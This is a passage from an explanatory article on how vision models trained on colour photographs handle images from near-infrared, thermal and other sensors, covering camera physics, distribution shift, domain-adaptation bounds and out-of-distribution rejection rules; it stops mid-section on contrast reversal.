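# When deployed vision models meet images from new kinds of sensor

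## What cameras record and what a vision model expects

Many outdoor security cameras record in colour by day and in infrared by night. For example, a camera covering a loading yard might send its video to a person detector, a program trained on daytime colour pictures to draw a box around each person in the frame. As the light fades, the camera moves its infrared-blocking filter aside and lights the yard with infrared lamps, which people barely notice, and the picture turns grey. The frames stay the same size, and the detector keeps drawing boxes. No error message appears, so the guard who relies on the boxes gets no warning that the detector is now processing a kind of picture it wasn't trained on.

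The detector is a vision model, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Almost all vision models are now neural networks. Developers collect images with the correct answers (the training data) and adjust the network's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs match those answers. Deploying the model means using it on new images, usually with the weights frozen. A difference between those images and the training data is called a distribution shift, and a new kind of sensor can cause one.

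Vision models do several jobs. Classification gives a whole image one label, such as "lorry". Detection gives each object a box and a label. Segmentation labels every pixel as road, person, wall and so on.

### How a colour camera makes an image

A camera chip is a grid of photodiodes, semiconductor elements that turn incoming light into electrical charge, typically one per pixel. A photodiode measures how much light arrives but almost nothing about its wavelength, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of colour filters over the grid. The usual mosaic is the Bayer pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. It puts half the pixels under green filters, a quarter under red and a quarter under blue. Each pixel therefore measures only one colour, and the camera's software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021),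 a survey of how phone cameras work, notes that two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimated this way.

The chip is made of silicon, which responds to wavelengths people can't see. Visible light runs from about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres (μm, thousandths of a millimetre), while silicon responds up to roughly 1.05 μm. Sunlight contains plenty of radiation in that extra range, which would give daylight scenes strange colours if nothing blocked it, as a University of North Carolina page, *Purpose of IR Filter in Color Cameras*, explains. Colour cameras therefore have an infrared-blocking (IR-cut) filter in front of the chip, which is the filter that moves at dusk.

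A dedicated processor, the image signal processor, turns the chip's output into a photograph through a series of corrections that take milliseconds in total. It subtracts the black level (the small positive value that the chip gives even in total darkness), replaces the readings of dead pixels and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. After demosaicing, it adjusts the white balance. It estimates how strongly the scene's illumination registers in red, green and blue, then divides each channel by its own estimate, so that white paper comes out white under a yellowish lamp. Further steps convert the chip's own red, green and blue values to a standard colour space, adjust the colours to make them more pleasing, reduce noise and compress the brightness range. The raw reading of a pixel has 10 to 14 bits (1,024 to 16,384 levels). The finished image usually has 8 to 10 bits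 per channel, most often 8, so each pixel becomes three whole numbers between 0 and 255.

Even the order of these steps varies. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) puts noise reduction before white balance, while *Mobile Computational Photography* puts it near the end of the standard sequence and notes that some processors do it twice. Much of the software is proprietary. Two manufacturers can buy the same image processor and tune it to produce different looks, and some manufacturers sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Colour filters also differ between sensor models.

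An image's sensor modality, or modality for short, is the physical quantity it records. Two colour cameras aimed at the same yard produce different numbers, but both record reflected visible light, so replacing one with the other is a camera change within a modality. In the loading yard at dusk, the modality changed.

### Near infrared: reflected light beyond the red

*IR in surveillance* (2026), a white paper by the manufacturer Axis, describes how "day-and-night" cameras like the yard camera work. In day mode, an IR-cut filter keeps infrared off the chip. In night mode, the filter moves aside and the chip collects both visible light and near infrared. Near infrared passes through the red, green and blue filters alike, so the three kinds of pixel no longer separate colours, and the camera delivers grey video. If the surroundings have no infrared, lamps supply it, normally at 0.85 μm. Some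 lamps use 0.94 μm, which reduces their faint red glow but works slightly less well with the chip. A few cameras also have a filter that blocks visible light, leaving only near infrared.

Near infrared is still reflected light. The scene needs a light source, objects cast shadows, and a camera can record through a window. At first glance, a night frame can look like an ordinary black-and-white photograph, but many materials reflect near infrared more or less strongly than visible light. Dark jackets can look pale, and pale ones can look dark. Leaves look much brighter than in visible light because they reflect near infrared strongly, and number plates are brighter than almost everything else in the frame. Ordinary lens glass also bends near infrared a little differently, so the focus shifts when the camera switches to near infrared, and the picture loses some sharpness unless the lens corrects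 for it.

A detector connected to such a camera may also receive both modalities many times in one night, without anyone having touched the equipment. Axis' *DayNight API*, the programming manual for this function, explains that the camera compares the brightness of the image with a threshold and then waits, by default for 3 to 5 seconds, before it changes mode. On a motorway at night, the headlights of a passing car can light the scene for longer than that, so the camera switches to colour and returns to night mode once the car has gone. Axis recommends a wait of more than 20 seconds in such places, but only 1 to 3 seconds beside a lamp with a motion sensor, where the aim is to return to colour quickly. A badly chosen threshold can also make the camera oscillate between the modes.

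Definitions of near infrared differ on where it ends. Axis gives a range of 0.7 to 1.5 μm and says camera sensors can usually detect it, but silicon sensors can't detect all of it. *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, a study of road scenes in fog and rain by Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, puts the limit at 1.0 μm, close to the longest wavelength silicon can detect. It defines short-wave infrared as 1.0 to 2.5 μm. Like near infrared, this is mainly reflected light in everyday scenes, but recording it takes other sensor materials, such as indium gallium arsenide or quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. Both short-wave cameras in the study produce a single grey channel.

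### Thermal infrared: radiation that objects emit

Thermal cameras detect the radiation that every object emits. The hotter the object, the shorter the wavelength at which this emission peaks. Wien's displacement law gives the peak in micrometres as about 2,898 divided by the temperature in kelvins. The surface of the Sun, at 5,780 K, peaks near 0.5 μm, in the middle of the visible band. A human body at 310 K peaks near 9.3 μm, more than ten times the wavelength of any visible light. Thermal cameras for everyday scenes therefore work in the long-wave infrared, which Mehra and colleagues put at 8 to 12 μm and Axis at 8 to 14 μm. A less common type uses the band from 3 to 5 μm. Silicon photodiodes do not respond at these wavelengths, so most uncooled thermal cameras use microbolometers, tiny elements whose electrical resistance changes as incoming radiation warms them.

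A thermal camera needs no lamp, and it works in complete darkness. Its image is tempting to read as a map of temperature, though that is only roughly right. How much a surface emits depends also on its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that compares it with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. For an opaque surface, and leaving out the air in between, the camera receives approximately

signal = e × (radiation of a perfect emitter at the object's temperature) + (1 − e) × (radiation arriving from the surroundings),

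where e is the emissivity. Asphalt has an emissivity of about 0.98, so its brightness in the image follows its temperature closely. Silver is near 0.02, and a silver surface mostly mirrors whatever stands around it. A hot silver pot in a cool room can look cool.

A thermal image lacks much of what a colour photograph contains. Print on a sign disappears if the ink and background have the same temperature and emissivity. Glass is transparent to visible light and near infrared but opaque to a thermal camera. People and animals, however, usually stand out against cooler ground. Axis therefore recommends thermal cameras for detecting that somebody is present and near-infrared cameras for identifying them. Both are commonly called "infrared cameras", which is misleading because a near-infrared image is closer to a colour photograph than to a thermal image.

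The table uses the band limits of Mehra and colleagues for the infrared rows.

| Modality | Wavelength (μm) | What mainly reaches the sensor | Usual sensor | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 0.4–0.7 | Reflected light | Silicon with colour filters and IR-cut filter | Three channels |
| Near infrared | 0.7–1.0 | Reflected sunlight or lamp light, often mixed with visible light | Silicon with the IR-cut filter removed | Grey |
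| Short-wave infrared | 1.0–2.5 | Reflected light | Indium gallium arsenide or quantum dots | Grey |
| Thermal (long-wave) infrared | 8–12 | Radiation that objects emit, plus some reflection | Microbolometers | Grey |

Other sensors differ more from photographic cameras. A depth camera records the distance to each point, an X-ray machine records how much radiation passes through a body, and an imaging radar records how strongly a scene reflects radio waves. All of them can produce a rectangular grid of numbers, which is nearly all a vision model's software needs to accept an input.

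### What a trained model takes as input

A vision model receives an image as an array. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the older pre-trained classifiers expect an array of shape 3 × H × W, with three colour channels, each with H rows and W columns of pixels, where H and W are at least 224. The user first rescales the pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, then subtracts a fixed mean from each channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). These constants come from the colour photographs in ImageNet, the large labelled collection used to train the classifiers, and stay the same for every input image. A mid-grey pixel with the value 128 in all three channels becomes about 0.07, 0.21 and 0.43. One of the library's standard detectors, *fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn*, has looser requirements. It takes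 a list of arrays of any size, ordered by channel, height and width, with values from 0 to 1.

The first layer of a typical network slides small filters over the array. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three channels has 27 weights. At each position, the network multiplies each of the 27 input numbers by its weight, adds up the products and passes the sum to later layers, which do similar arithmetic. This arithmetic works on any numbers, so it doesn't require the first channel to have come from red light, or from light at all.

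To run on an image, a vision model only needs the image to have the right shape. In *Dimensionality mismatch help*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, someone feeds black-and-white pictures to a pre-trained classifier and the program stops, because the first layer requires three channels and each picture has one. A reply suggests expanding the single channel to three. This removes the error because the software checks how many channels there are, but not where they came from.

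Copying the grey channel is common well beyond that thread. Another forum post, *Feeding single channel images to three channel pre-trained model*, concerns grey CT scans, which are X-ray images, and a network pre-trained on ImageNet. It compares copying the channel with filling the two spare channels with zeros or ones, using pictures of handwritten digits. The poster prefers copying because, to the human eye, the result looks essentially the same as the original.

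Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) did the same with thermal images in *Thermo-VL*, which adds a thermal branch to Molmo, an existing vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text). Molmo's image component requires three channels, so they copied each thermal image into all three. Their figures show the thermal images in bright heat colours for readers, but the model receives the grey copies. The alternative is to give the model the false colours too. *Vision-Language Models for Infrared Industrial Sensing in Additive Manufacturing Scene Description* (2025), a study of 3D-printing equipment, prepares its thermal frames in copied grey and in two standard colour scales, magma and viridis. Copied grey stays close to the physical measurement. The colour scales may come closer to the statistics of ordinary photographs, but they add artificial edges where one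 colour changes to another. The study tests all three because the best choice is not obvious in advance.

The readings also have to fit into the 8 bits that these models usually get. Mehra and colleagues clip the most extreme values of their short-wave frames, stretch the rest over the range from 0 to 255, and pass the result to models trained on visible-light images. The choice of scale has further consequences for thermal readings.

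The software allows all of this, so accuracy can fall while the program runs normally. PyTorch's documentation says that the right preparation depends on how the developers trained a given model and can differ even between versions of its weights. It warns that the wrong preparation "may lead to decreased accuracy or incorrect outputs." In the loading yard, nobody had to write the line of code that copies the channel, because common video software automatically decodes grey footage into three equal channels.

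### How to score detection and segmentation

Measuring whether a model still works requires images with known answers and a rule for comparing the model's predictions with those answers. The usual rule starts from intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. If a detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high around a person, and the true box is the same size but 50 pixels to the right, the two boxes share 10,000 pixels and together cover 30,000, so the IoU is one third. The threshold for counting a prediction as correct is a convention. Mehra and colleagues, who compare outlines of objects instead of boxes, accept an IoU of 0.3. At the more common threshold of 0.5, the prediction in this example would count as a false alarm and the person as missed.

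Precision is the share of the detector's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. A detector gives each box a confidence value, and lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. AP50 summarizes precision over the whole range of recall, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the real object is at least 50%. For segmentation, the usual measure is mIoU, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions across classes, from 0 to 1. Higher is better for both. mIoU weights every class equally, so pedestrians count as much as the road even if they fill only 1% of the frame.

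## What kind of distribution shift a new sensor modality causes

If the yard detector's AP50 drops after dusk, the score alone doesn't show why. The night frames may look different, fewer people may be at work, or a fox may have entered the yard. Statisticians name these changes separately because each requires different assumptions and a different correction. Researchers usually classify a change of sensor as covariate shift. That is reasonable for detecting people, but the standard correction for covariate shift relies on overlap between the distributions of old and new images, and with a new modality there may be none.

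### Covariate, label, concept and semantic shift

A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each combination of image x and correct label y. This joint distribution is the product of p(x), which is how often each image occurs, and p(y|x), which is the probability of a label given the image. How often each label is correct across all images is p(y). For a simple classifier that only decides whether a frame contains a person, p(person) is 0.3 if 30 of every 100 frames contain one. The value of p(person|x) is close to 1 for a sharp daytime frame with somebody in the middle, but might be 0.5 for a dark smudge beside a fence.

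The names for the different kinds of dataset shift took time to settle. Quiñonero-Candela (2009) covered covariate shift and prior probability shift under separate headings in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) set out to unify the competing terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). Winter fog makes pale frames more common in the yard, but any given frame would still get the same label as in summer. In label shift, also called prior probability shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the distribution of images within each label, stays the same. Before Christmas the yard is twice as busy and p(person) rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the people look the same as before. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. If the site manager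 decides that a driver inside a forklift no longer counts as a person, the same frame gets a new label.

Semantic shift, a term from research on neural networks, is a change in the set of labels. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) says it occurs when the test set shares no labels with the training set, so that p(y) was 0 in training for every test label. For example, a fox is a semantic shift for a classifier trained only on "person" and "lorry". The boundary is not always clear. If a classifier is trained on dogs and vehicles and then shown a cat, the cat is a new class according to the label names. But the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is only an unusual animal. Yang and colleagues removed such cases from their test images because they could be either kind of shift.

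Unlabelled images alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the classifier finds people in 30% of daytime frames and 10% of night frames. There may have been fewer people at night, or there may have been just as many and the classifier missed two in three. Tasche (2023) explains that, in general, many joint distributions fit the same set of inputs, so anyone who wants to estimate how common each class is must first restrict the possibilities. People often do this by reasoning about causes and then assuming either label shift or covariate shift. In the yard, it helps to know that the camera moved its filter at 5 p.m., since this changes the pictures and not the number of people. But many of the staff also go home at 5 p.m., so the number of people may also have changed.

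### Testing the case for covariate shift

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review for safety engineers, use a model that learned from daytime images and then works at night as their example of covariate shift. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list sensor characteristics among its causes, next to changes of background. The argument behind this classification has three premises:

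1. The new sensor produces different images, so p(x) changes.
2. The task stays the same and no new classes appear. A person is still a person in infrared.
3. Any given image has the same correct label in use as it would have had in training, so p(y|x) stays the same.

If all of them hold, the shift is covariate shift by definition.

A new sensor modality changes p(x), the distribution of input images. For example, a grey frame copied into three channels has identical values in all three at every pixel, which almost never happens in a frame from a colour camera. Whether new classes also appear depends on the site. If foxes appear only at night, the night images add semantic shift to the shift caused by the sensor.

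The premise that p(y|x) stays the same is harder to justify. By definition, p(y|x) is p(x, y) divided by p(x). If the training data contained no thermal images, p(x, y) and p(x) are both 0 for every thermal image, so the old p(y|x) is undefined there and the new one can't be equal to it. In practice, people assume that annotators would have labelled a thermal frame of a person "person" if they had come across one. This assumption about the task is reasonable, but the training data can't confirm it.

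Statisticians call the set of inputs that can actually occur the support of a distribution, and here the new images lie outside the support of the training data. Jaziri and colleagues write this into their definition of covariate shift, in which the test images include regions that the training images never reach. In much older work on covariate shift, however, the two sets of images overlap, and the standard repair needs that overlap. It gives each training example the weight

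weight = p(x) in use ÷ p(x) in training.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training frames show clear weather and 100 show fog, but in winter the yard is foggy half the time. Giving each clear frame a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and each foggy frame a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 makes the training set match the winter mix. As long as p(y|x) hasn't changed, a classifier that fits the weighted set also suits the winter. If the owner then installs a thermal camera, all 1,000 colour frames get a weight of 0, because a thermal camera never produces them, and the training set has no thermal frames to reweight.

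A large collection of web pictures may well include a few thermal images. The weighting formula can then be applied, but it doesn't help much. With three thermal images in a million, each would get a weight of about 333,000 and the rest a weight of 0, so the model would in effect learn from three pictures. Outsiders often can't check how many thermal images there are. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that most mainstream vision-language models are either closed or open only in their weights, so researchers have no direct access to the training data.

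Near infrared is a milder case, since a grey night frame somewhat resembles a black-and-white photograph. But even black-and-white photographs can be unusual for a model that learned mainly from colour. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted the images of ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories, by how far they were in content and, separately, in style from the 1,000-category subset that developers commonly use for training. On the style scale, the images went from sharp colour photographs to low-resolution monochrome ones.

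Images from a new sensor may also lack the information needed to determine some labels. A red traffic light is easy to tell from a green one in a colour photograph, but the two look alike in a thermal image unless the lit lamp is noticeably warmer than the others, in which case its position shows which colour is lit. If the lamps look equally warm and the light is red half the time, p(red|x) is close to 0 or 1 for most colour photographs but 0.5 for every thermal image, and training can't bring the error on thermal images below 50%. An annotator who saw only the thermal image couldn't name the colour either. The error arises because the sensor didn't record the colour, so this isn't strictly concept shift, in which the same image would change its label. The same applies to signs whose print disappears in a thermal image.

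A new modality can also cause true concept shift if an old image and a new one are nearly identical but need different labels. Suppose a guard wants alerts for people in dark jackets. A dark jacket can look pale in near infrared, so a night frame of one may have practically the same pixel values as a black-and-white photograph of a pale jacket, though only the dark jacket should trigger an alert.

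Whether "covariate shift" is the right name depends on the task as well as the sensor. Covariate shift with missing support describes finding people well, and the missing support is the harder part to repair. The name is misleading for reading colours or print in thermal images. A new visible-light camera usually comes closer to textbook covariate shift, because its images still contain colour and have much more in common with the old ones.

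### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, offer a way to limit the error on new images without assuming overlap or an unchanged labelling rule. Their setting is a classifier that answers yes or no. It learns from a source domain (colour frames, with or without a person) and then works on a target domain (infrared frames). They prove that

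target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ.

The source error is the share of colour frames that the classifier gets wrong, and the target error is the same share for infrared frames. The other two terms depend on H, the set of all classifiers that training could in principle produce, such as those given by every possible setting of one network's weights.

λ (lambda) measures whether one classifier could do both jobs. For each member of H, add its source error to its target error. λ is the smallest sum that any member achieves. If some setting of the weights would make the network wrong on 1% of colour frames and 1% of infrared frames, λ is at most 0.02.

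The HΔH-divergence measures how much the two domains differ in how often classifiers in H disagree with each other. Any two classifiers in H have one rate of disagreement on colour frames and another on infrared frames. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2. It reaches 2, for instance, if two classifiers agree on every colour frame and disagree on every infrared frame. Colour frames then provide no grounds for choosing between the two, although at least one of them must be wrong about many infrared frames.

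To prove the inequality above, let h* be the member of H with the smallest combined error on colour and infrared frames. Wherever the trained classifier is wrong about an infrared frame, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The target error is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on infrared frames. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on colour frames by at most ½ × divergence. They can disagree on a colour frame only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on colour frames is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these bounds gives the inequality, since the source and target errors of h* add up to λ.

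Estimating the divergence takes no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can train another classifier to tell source images from target images and convert its mistakes into an estimate:

estimated divergence = 2 × (1 − error rate on source images − error rate on target images).

A classifier that mistakes 10% of each group gives 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 2. The classifier has to come from a set built from the disagreements between hypotheses in H, and finding the best one is usually computationally intractable. The full theorem also adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of images grows. These caveats matter little for colour photographs and grey thermal frames copied into three channels, because a program can separate them by checking whether the three channels are equal. For a flexible network, the divergence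 will therefore be at or near 2.

If the source error is 0.05, the divergence is 2 and λ is 0.02, the target error is at most 0.05 + 1 + 0.02 = 1.07. No error rate can be higher than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. With the same source error and λ, a divergence of 0.2 would lower the limit to 0.17. The divergence would have to be below 0.86 to guarantee that the classifier is right more often than wrong.

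The value 1.07 is an upper limit on the classifier's error on infrared frames, so it does not imply that the classifier will fail on them. The divergence comes from the worst pair of classifiers in H, while training produces one particular classifier. Suppose one classifier recognises people by their outline and another by skin colour. If both are wrong on 5% of colour frames, both get the limit of 1.07, but in infrared the first might be wrong on 8% of frames and the second on 50%. The divergence can also be high when a camera change is harmless. A network may be able to recognise a replacement colour camera by its noise, which would push the divergence towards 2 even if the classifier works as well as before. Finding out how well a classifier works on a new modality requires measuring its zero-shot accuracy, which is its accuracy on that modality without further training on it.

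The inequality still helps distinguish two problems: missing support makes the divergence large, while lost labels make λ large. For example, if the traffic light is red half the time and the thermal image gives no clue to its colour, every classifier has a target error of 0.5, so λ is at least 0.5. Ben-David and colleagues note that in such a case we can't hope to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone. Labelled thermal images wouldn't help with the traffic light either, so the owner needs a colour camera.

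Where λ is small, some labelled images from the new sensor can help a great deal. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that minimizes α × target error + (1 − α) × source error, where α is from 0 to 1. This mixture differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ). For the numbers above and α = 0.9, that limit is 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102, even though the divergence is still at its maximum. However, a small set of labelled infrared images gives only a rough measurement of the target error. The theorem covers only yes-or-no classification, so it does not directly limit AP50 or mIoU.

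### Which images should a detector reject?

If theory can't guarantee that the model's answers are right, the system can still refuse some images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which is separate from the yard's person detector, scores each image and rejects those whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold. A rejected image might go to a human or to another model. Deciding which images to reject is hard, and researchers have given at least three answers. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) brings five neighbouring fields under one framework (anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection), which gives some idea of how many versions of the question exist. Long and colleagues compare the question to the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They would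 rather measure how far an image has shifted than argue about whether it is out-of-distribution.

One common answer is to reject only images of new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, 2024) defines the task as finding test samples outside the categories of the training data. Many tests of such detectors leave out familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) includes these images and counts them as familiar, so a good detector has to accept them. Yang, Zhou and Liu argue that machine learning aims to generalize beyond its training data, and that a detector that rejects every change in lighting or contrast works against that aim. One of their tests is based on a hospital system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The system is trained on X-rays from one source and must accept X-rays from other hospitals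 and machines.

In the same test, the images that the detector should reject include 544 CT images of COVID-19, grouped with X-rays of bones. Medicine treats CT as a separate modality because a computer reconstructs a cross-section of the body from many X-ray measurements. Yang, Zhou and Liu state that their images for rejection come from completely different classes, yet these scans show the disease the system has to find. In effect, the detector should accept images from a new machine within the same modality but reject images from a new modality, even though the definition mentions only classes.

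In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues make a different case for concentrating on new classes. They grant that recent work has moved towards catching a model's mistakes, but point out that some systems keep learning after deployment. Such a system needs to notice new kinds of object so that somebody can collect and label examples. A fox in the yard would be worth collecting even if it had caused no false alarm. To test this ability, the new classes mustn't also differ in style, because a detector could then score well by reacting to the style alone. The researchers therefore took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the same source as the training images, and spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the old ones. (Violas had to go, since they look almost exactly like violins.)

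They then tried nine scoring methods on 13 network designs. The newer methods reacted more strongly to changes in style than to new classes, and at finding new classes they hardly improved on the simplest score, the classifier's probability for its top answer. Long and colleagues, however, found with their graded images that the degree of change in content mattered far more for most methods than the degree of change in style. They suspect that ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style. When they generated images with such changes, such as paper cut-outs, many methods became better at rejecting images as the style moved further away. Both studies used photographs, artwork and generated pictures, so they are weak evidence about infrared. But anyone who uses an OOD detector to find new classes should expect some alarms about appearance as well.

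The opposite answer is to reject every shifted image, whatever it shows. The best defence of this seemingly wasteful policy comes from safety engineering. Hodge and colleagues describe the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the makers of a system claim that it is safe. Nobody can assume that the safety guarantees hold outside those conditions. If a maker has tested a pedestrian detector only with colour cameras, those tests don't show that it is reliable on infrared images. On this view, the system should reject an infrared frame even if the detector would be right about it.

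Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned to detect it. Near-infrared frames could fall into either group, depending on the yard system's specification. They are outside the domain if the specification is for "colour video", but inside if it covers "day and night", in which case the developers have failed to cover something they promised.

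Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the detector should reject the images that the deployed model gets wrong. Real models classify some shifted images of known classes correctly and others incorrectly, so it makes sense neither to accept them all nor to reject them all. Averly and Chao compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with a version from CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. On ImageNet-R, which consists of artworks and other renditions of familiar objects, the standard network classified 36.2% of the images correctly and the CLIP version 60.6%. With the CLIP version, accepting every image would let through wrong answers on 39.4% of them, and rejecting every image would discard the correct answers on the rest. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because a classifier had got them wrong, the standard network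 scored 0.0% and the CLIP version 22.8%, so rejecting the whole set would discard correct answers only from the CLIP version.

This definition comes closest to what a user cares about and, unlike the other two, covers ordinary mistakes on familiar images. It also removes the apparent conflict between making models robust and making them cautious. Averly and Chao found that the more accurate a model was on shifted images, the better its scores generally separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

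Deciding whether an image belongs in the rejected group requires the correct label, which nobody has when the model is in use. We can therefore use the definition to evaluate a detector on labelled test images, but not to sort new images as they arrive. The rejected group also changes whenever the developers update the model. Under this definition, a lucky guess counts as a success, which matters more for a car than for a photo album.

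Lin and colleagues argue that vision-language models have no closed list of categories, so "new class" has no clear meaning for them. Without access to the training data, it is also hard to establish which images count as shifted. A model's mistakes can still be observed if someone has labelled the images. Lin and colleagues define unfamiliar images by what training is likely to have neglected, namely objects with little connection to the main scene and objects in an unusual form. A familiar object in infrared could arguably count as an object in an unusual form, although they don't define that category by sensor.

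### Four images as a test

The differences become clearer with specific images. In the table, the model is the yard's person detector.

| Image | Reject new classes only | Reject everything shifted | Reject the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in near infrared, correctly detected | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Thermal image of a person in false colour | Accept | Reject | Depends on the boxes |
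| Person filmed by a higher-resolution colour camera | Accept | Reject, if read strictly | Accept if the boxes are correct |
| Unknown animal in near infrared | Reject | Reject | Reject only if the model boxes it as a person |

The pedestrian in near infrared is the best example in favor of Averly and Chao's definition, because rejecting the frame would deprive the guard of a correct alert. But suppose the model misses the next pedestrian. Under the new-classes rule, the OOD detector should accept that frame too, since a person is a familiar class, and the guard gets no alert. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about a change of sensor, because the rule treats the whole change of modality as something the model should handle, whether or not it does.

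The thermal image's colour scale doesn't change the class or bring the image back into the training data, but it could change the boxes. Suppose the model finds the person in a copied grey frame and misses the same person in false colour. Under Averly and Chao's definition, the grey picture counts as one to accept and the false-colour picture as one to reject, although both come from the same temperature readings. That is the right result for judging the complete system, including its software, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the sensor itself has changed.

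A new colour camera is the hardest case for the rule that rejects everything shifted. Its images differ from the old ones, so applying the rule strictly would shut down the system after every camera upgrade. Safety engineers can avoid this by specifying an acceptable range, such as any colour camera above a certain resolution. "Shifted" then means outside the specification. This test is more practical than rejecting any difference in p(x), but its reliability depends on the evidence that the model works across the specified range.

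All three rules reject the unknown animal if the model is a classifier that must choose between "person" and "lorry". Averly and Chao, who study classifiers, say that images of new classes are always misclassified. But a person detector can draw no box, which is the correct output for a fox. The frame then passes under Averly and Chao's definition, while the new-classes rule still rejects it. Whether that is a nuisance depends on whether anybody wants to collect pictures of foxes. If the model has a general class "animal", the fox may not even be a new class.

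It seems sensible to start by rejecting every image from a new kind of sensor. Until someone has labelled a set of these images, nobody knows which ones the model gets wrong, and a rule that rejects only new classes would let through all the missed pedestrians, because pedestrians are not a new class. Once there are labelled images, it is better to decide what to reject based on the model's mistakes, and images it handles reliably can be accepted.

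What to do with a rejected image depends on the kind of shift. A thermal frame might go to a model for thermal images, a photo of a fox might go to someone who labels new classes, and a frame from a faulty camera might be discarded. Jaziri and colleagues show that one score per image generally isn't enough to choose between such actions. In their experiments with small photographs, common scores separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. They also prove that, under mild conditions, two different shifts can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

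## Why models trained on visible light misread other images

A model can fail on a new modality because the images lack the information it needs, or because it misreads information that is there. *Reducing the feature divergence of RGB and near-infrared images using Switchable Normalization* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports a test that helps separate these causes. The test used aerial pictures of farmland, taken with cameras that record near infrared alongside red, green and blue, to train a segmentation network to mark things like standing water and clusters of weeds. A network trained on colour reached an mIoU of 46.05% on colour images but only 18.29% on near infrared. The same design trained on near infrared, with the single channel copied into three, reached 44.22% on near infrared and 23.39% on colour. So the near-infrared images contain nearly as much of the information this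 task needs as the colour images do, and most of the colour-trained network's drop in accuracy comes from how it processes them.

At least five changes can cause models trained on visible light to misread other images. A new sensor usually introduces several at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Lost colour

When software copies a grey channel into three, the three channels are identical. Suppose one unit in the first layer subtracts the green value from the red value, so it responds to red. For a red jacket with pixel values (200, 40, 40), its output is 160. In near infrared the same jacket might be (150, 150, 150), which gives an output of 0, the same as for a grey concrete wall. (The fixed ImageNet constants make the three copies slightly different, so the real output isn't exactly 0, but it no longer depends on colour.) Later layers can't use this unit to separate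 the jacket from a wall behind it.

How much this matters depends on how heavily the model relies on colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one visual cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured what share of its original accuracy each model kept. In greyscale, a standard ResNet-50 kept 92.4%, the image component of CLIP kept 98.4%, and MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, kept 85.9%. Twenty volunteers kept 99.9%. The test was fairly lenient, because the researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

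Colour mattered more in other fields. Networks trained on medical images lost a lot of accuracy on most of the five datasets when the images were converted to greyscale, probably because diagnosis depends partly on the colour of stained cells or skin. Networks for aerial images also got noticeably worse.

Losing colour is probably one of the smaller problems for a person detector. A greyscale photograph still shows dark things as dark and pale things as pale, which an infrared image often doesn't, so experiments that turn visible-light images grey or jitter their colours are useful controls.

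### Changed and reversed contrast

A unit that detects edges compares neighbouring pixels, for example by subtracting the left pixel from the right. In visible light, if a dark jacket at level 60 is to the left of a wall at level 150, the unit's output at the edge is +90. In near infrared, the jacket might be at 180 and the wall still at 150, which gives −30. Many networks pass each output through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative values to zero, so this unit would no longer respond to the edge.

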